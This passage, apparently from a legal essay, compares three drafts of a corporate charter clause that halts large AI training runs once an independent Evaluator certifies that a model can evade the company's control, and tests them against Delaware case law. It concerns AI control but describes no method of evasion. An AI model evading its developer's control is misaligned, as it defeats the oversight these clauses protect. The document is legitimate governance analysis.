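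Several exceptions together are looser than any one of them, because the company needs only one to apply. Suppose a clause has five, and for a given run the company has a one in five chance of persuading a court that each applies. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

In reality, the company's chances under the five exceptions would not be independent, since a judge who distrusts one argument will probably distrust the next. But a company still does better with five chances than with one. If one exception depends on what "the board determines in good faith", the company will use that one, and the strictness of the other four will hardly matter.

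Each condition added to an exception makes it narrower, because the company has to meet all of them. A drafter who is worried about an exception should therefore add conditions to it. A second, milder exception for the cases the first one excludes would give the company another way to avoid the halt.

### One clause drafted three ways

Suppose the Evaluator has certified that a company's newest model can evade the company's control, so a halt has begun. A rival then releases a stronger model, and a senior Pentagon official emails the company asking it to keep going. Management wants to start a three-month training run of 10^26 operations to build the next flagship. It calls the run safety research because the model would be an excellent alignment researcher. No court has ruled on a stop clause, so the outcomes below are predictions based on cases about similar wording.

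The loose draft reads:

> During a halt the corporation shall not train any model using more than 10^25 operations, except for safety research, national security, competitive necessity or other purposes the board determines in good faith to be appropriate. A halt ends when the board is satisfied that the risks have been mitigated.

The middling draft reads:

> During a halt the corporation shall not train any model using more than 10^25 operations, except (a) training required by a binding government order, or (b) training that all the independent directors reasonably determine to be necessary for safety research. The corporation shall give its stockholders ten days' written notice of training under (b). A halt ends when the Evaluator certifies that the corporation can reliably control the model that caused it.

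The tight draft reads:

> 1. During a halt, neither the corporation nor any subsidiary shall train a model whose training takes more than 10^25 operations in total.
> 2. The only exception is further training of an existing model, if the Evaluator certifies in advance that the training is necessary (a) to repair a security flaw in a model that customers already use, or (b) to test a method of controlling the model that caused the halt.
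> 3. Training under paragraph 2 shall take no more than 10^23 operations in total during any one halt. Each certificate expires after thirty days.
> 4. The corporation shall give the Evaluator and the Guardian ten days' written notice of training under paragraph 2, and must prove that paragraph 2 applies.
> 5. The Guardian may sue to enforce this article at the corporation's expense.
> 6. A halt ends only when the Evaluator certifies that the corporation can reliably control the model that caused it.
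> 7. This article prevails over every other provision of this charter.

The table shows whether each of the company's reasons would justify the run.

| Reason | Loose | Middling | Tight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's stronger model | Yes, as "competitive necessity" | No | No |
| The official's email | Yes, as "national security" | No, because it is not an order | No |
| The "safety research" label | Yes, if the directors believe it | Only if the independent directors all agree and their view is reasonable | No |

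Under the loose draft, the board decides whether the exception applies. A court would review whether the directors were informed, disinterested and honest. The directors need only one sincere reason to invoke the exception, and they would have three. Even if a judge found the safety label absurd, they could still rely on the words "other purposes". Training would almost certainly continue, and a well-advised stockholder might not bother to sue.

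The middling draft gives the first decision to the independent directors, any one of whom can keep the halt in force. If they all approve the exception, training would still stop for ten days, during which a stockholder could ask for an injunction. The judge would ask whether reasonable directors could think the research needed a new flagship, much as Laster expected a court to test the Goosehead board's decisions. The company would produce studies of AI systems doing alignment research and cite ThoughtWorks to argue for deference. After the ten days, a stockholder who had quickly obtained a launch schedule or sales forecast for the "research" model would have a good chance of stopping the run. Without such evidence, the stockholder would probably lose.

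Under the tight draft, the Evaluator decides, but it could not approve this run even if management persuaded it, because the flagship would be a new model and the run is a thousand times the cap. A court would only have to check for a certificate and compare two numbers. The Guardian should get an injunction within weeks, and training would stop. The company could still apply to end the halt, propose a charter amendment, or obey any binding federal order. Its researchers could also resign and start another company, which no charter can prevent.

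### Validity and emergencies

A charter article with a narrow exception will one day forbid something almost everyone wants, and the investors losing money will then argue that the whole article is invalid.

That argument became weaker in 2026. In Moelis, the Delaware Supreme Court treated the founder's rights as voidable because the company could lawfully have put them in its charter, as Hoggatt and colleagues explain. Those rights required the founder's approval for eighteen kinds of action, including adopting the annual budget and entering any new line of business that needed more than $20 million. Courts had hinted in earlier cases that some core board powers might be beyond the reach of any charter, but in his Goosehead opinion, Laster thinks the Supreme Court implicitly rejected that idea in Moelis. He also infers that a charter can reshape directors' fiduciary duties along with their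 powers, which would answer the objection that defeated AFSCME's bylaw.

One judge drew these inferences from what the Supreme Court did not say, in an opinion approving a settlement that both sides supported. A right to approve a budget also differs from a ban on a company's main activity. Moelis makes it hard to challenge an old restriction in the abstract, but the order in the Delaware Supreme Court's BRP case distinguishes that from a challenge to how someone has used a restriction in a particular situation. Wagner lost partly because she had not alleged that Baldwin ever used his rights. An investor who sued during a halt would not have that problem but would still need a convincing reason why the halt was unlawful.

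The lack of flexibility is a better objection. A narrow emergency term can supply some, and faster than a charter amendment would:

> The Evaluator and the Guardian may jointly permit training that paragraph 2 does not cover if they certify that the training is necessary to prevent imminent death or serious injury, and that withdrawing a model would not prevent that harm. Such training shall take no more than 10^23 operations. The permission expires after fourteen days, and they may renew it once.

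Because this term describes the harm rather than its cause, it can cover an accident that nobody predicted. The rival's new model, the company's falling share price and an email from an official would not qualify. The hospital model would qualify only if withdrawing it would itself endanger patients, perhaps because the hospitals no longer had enough staff to work without it.

A capped exception would not cover some emergencies. If only a new frontier model could protect the power grid from an attack, the company would need a binding government order to train it. A cap high enough to allow that model would also allow the company's next flagship model.
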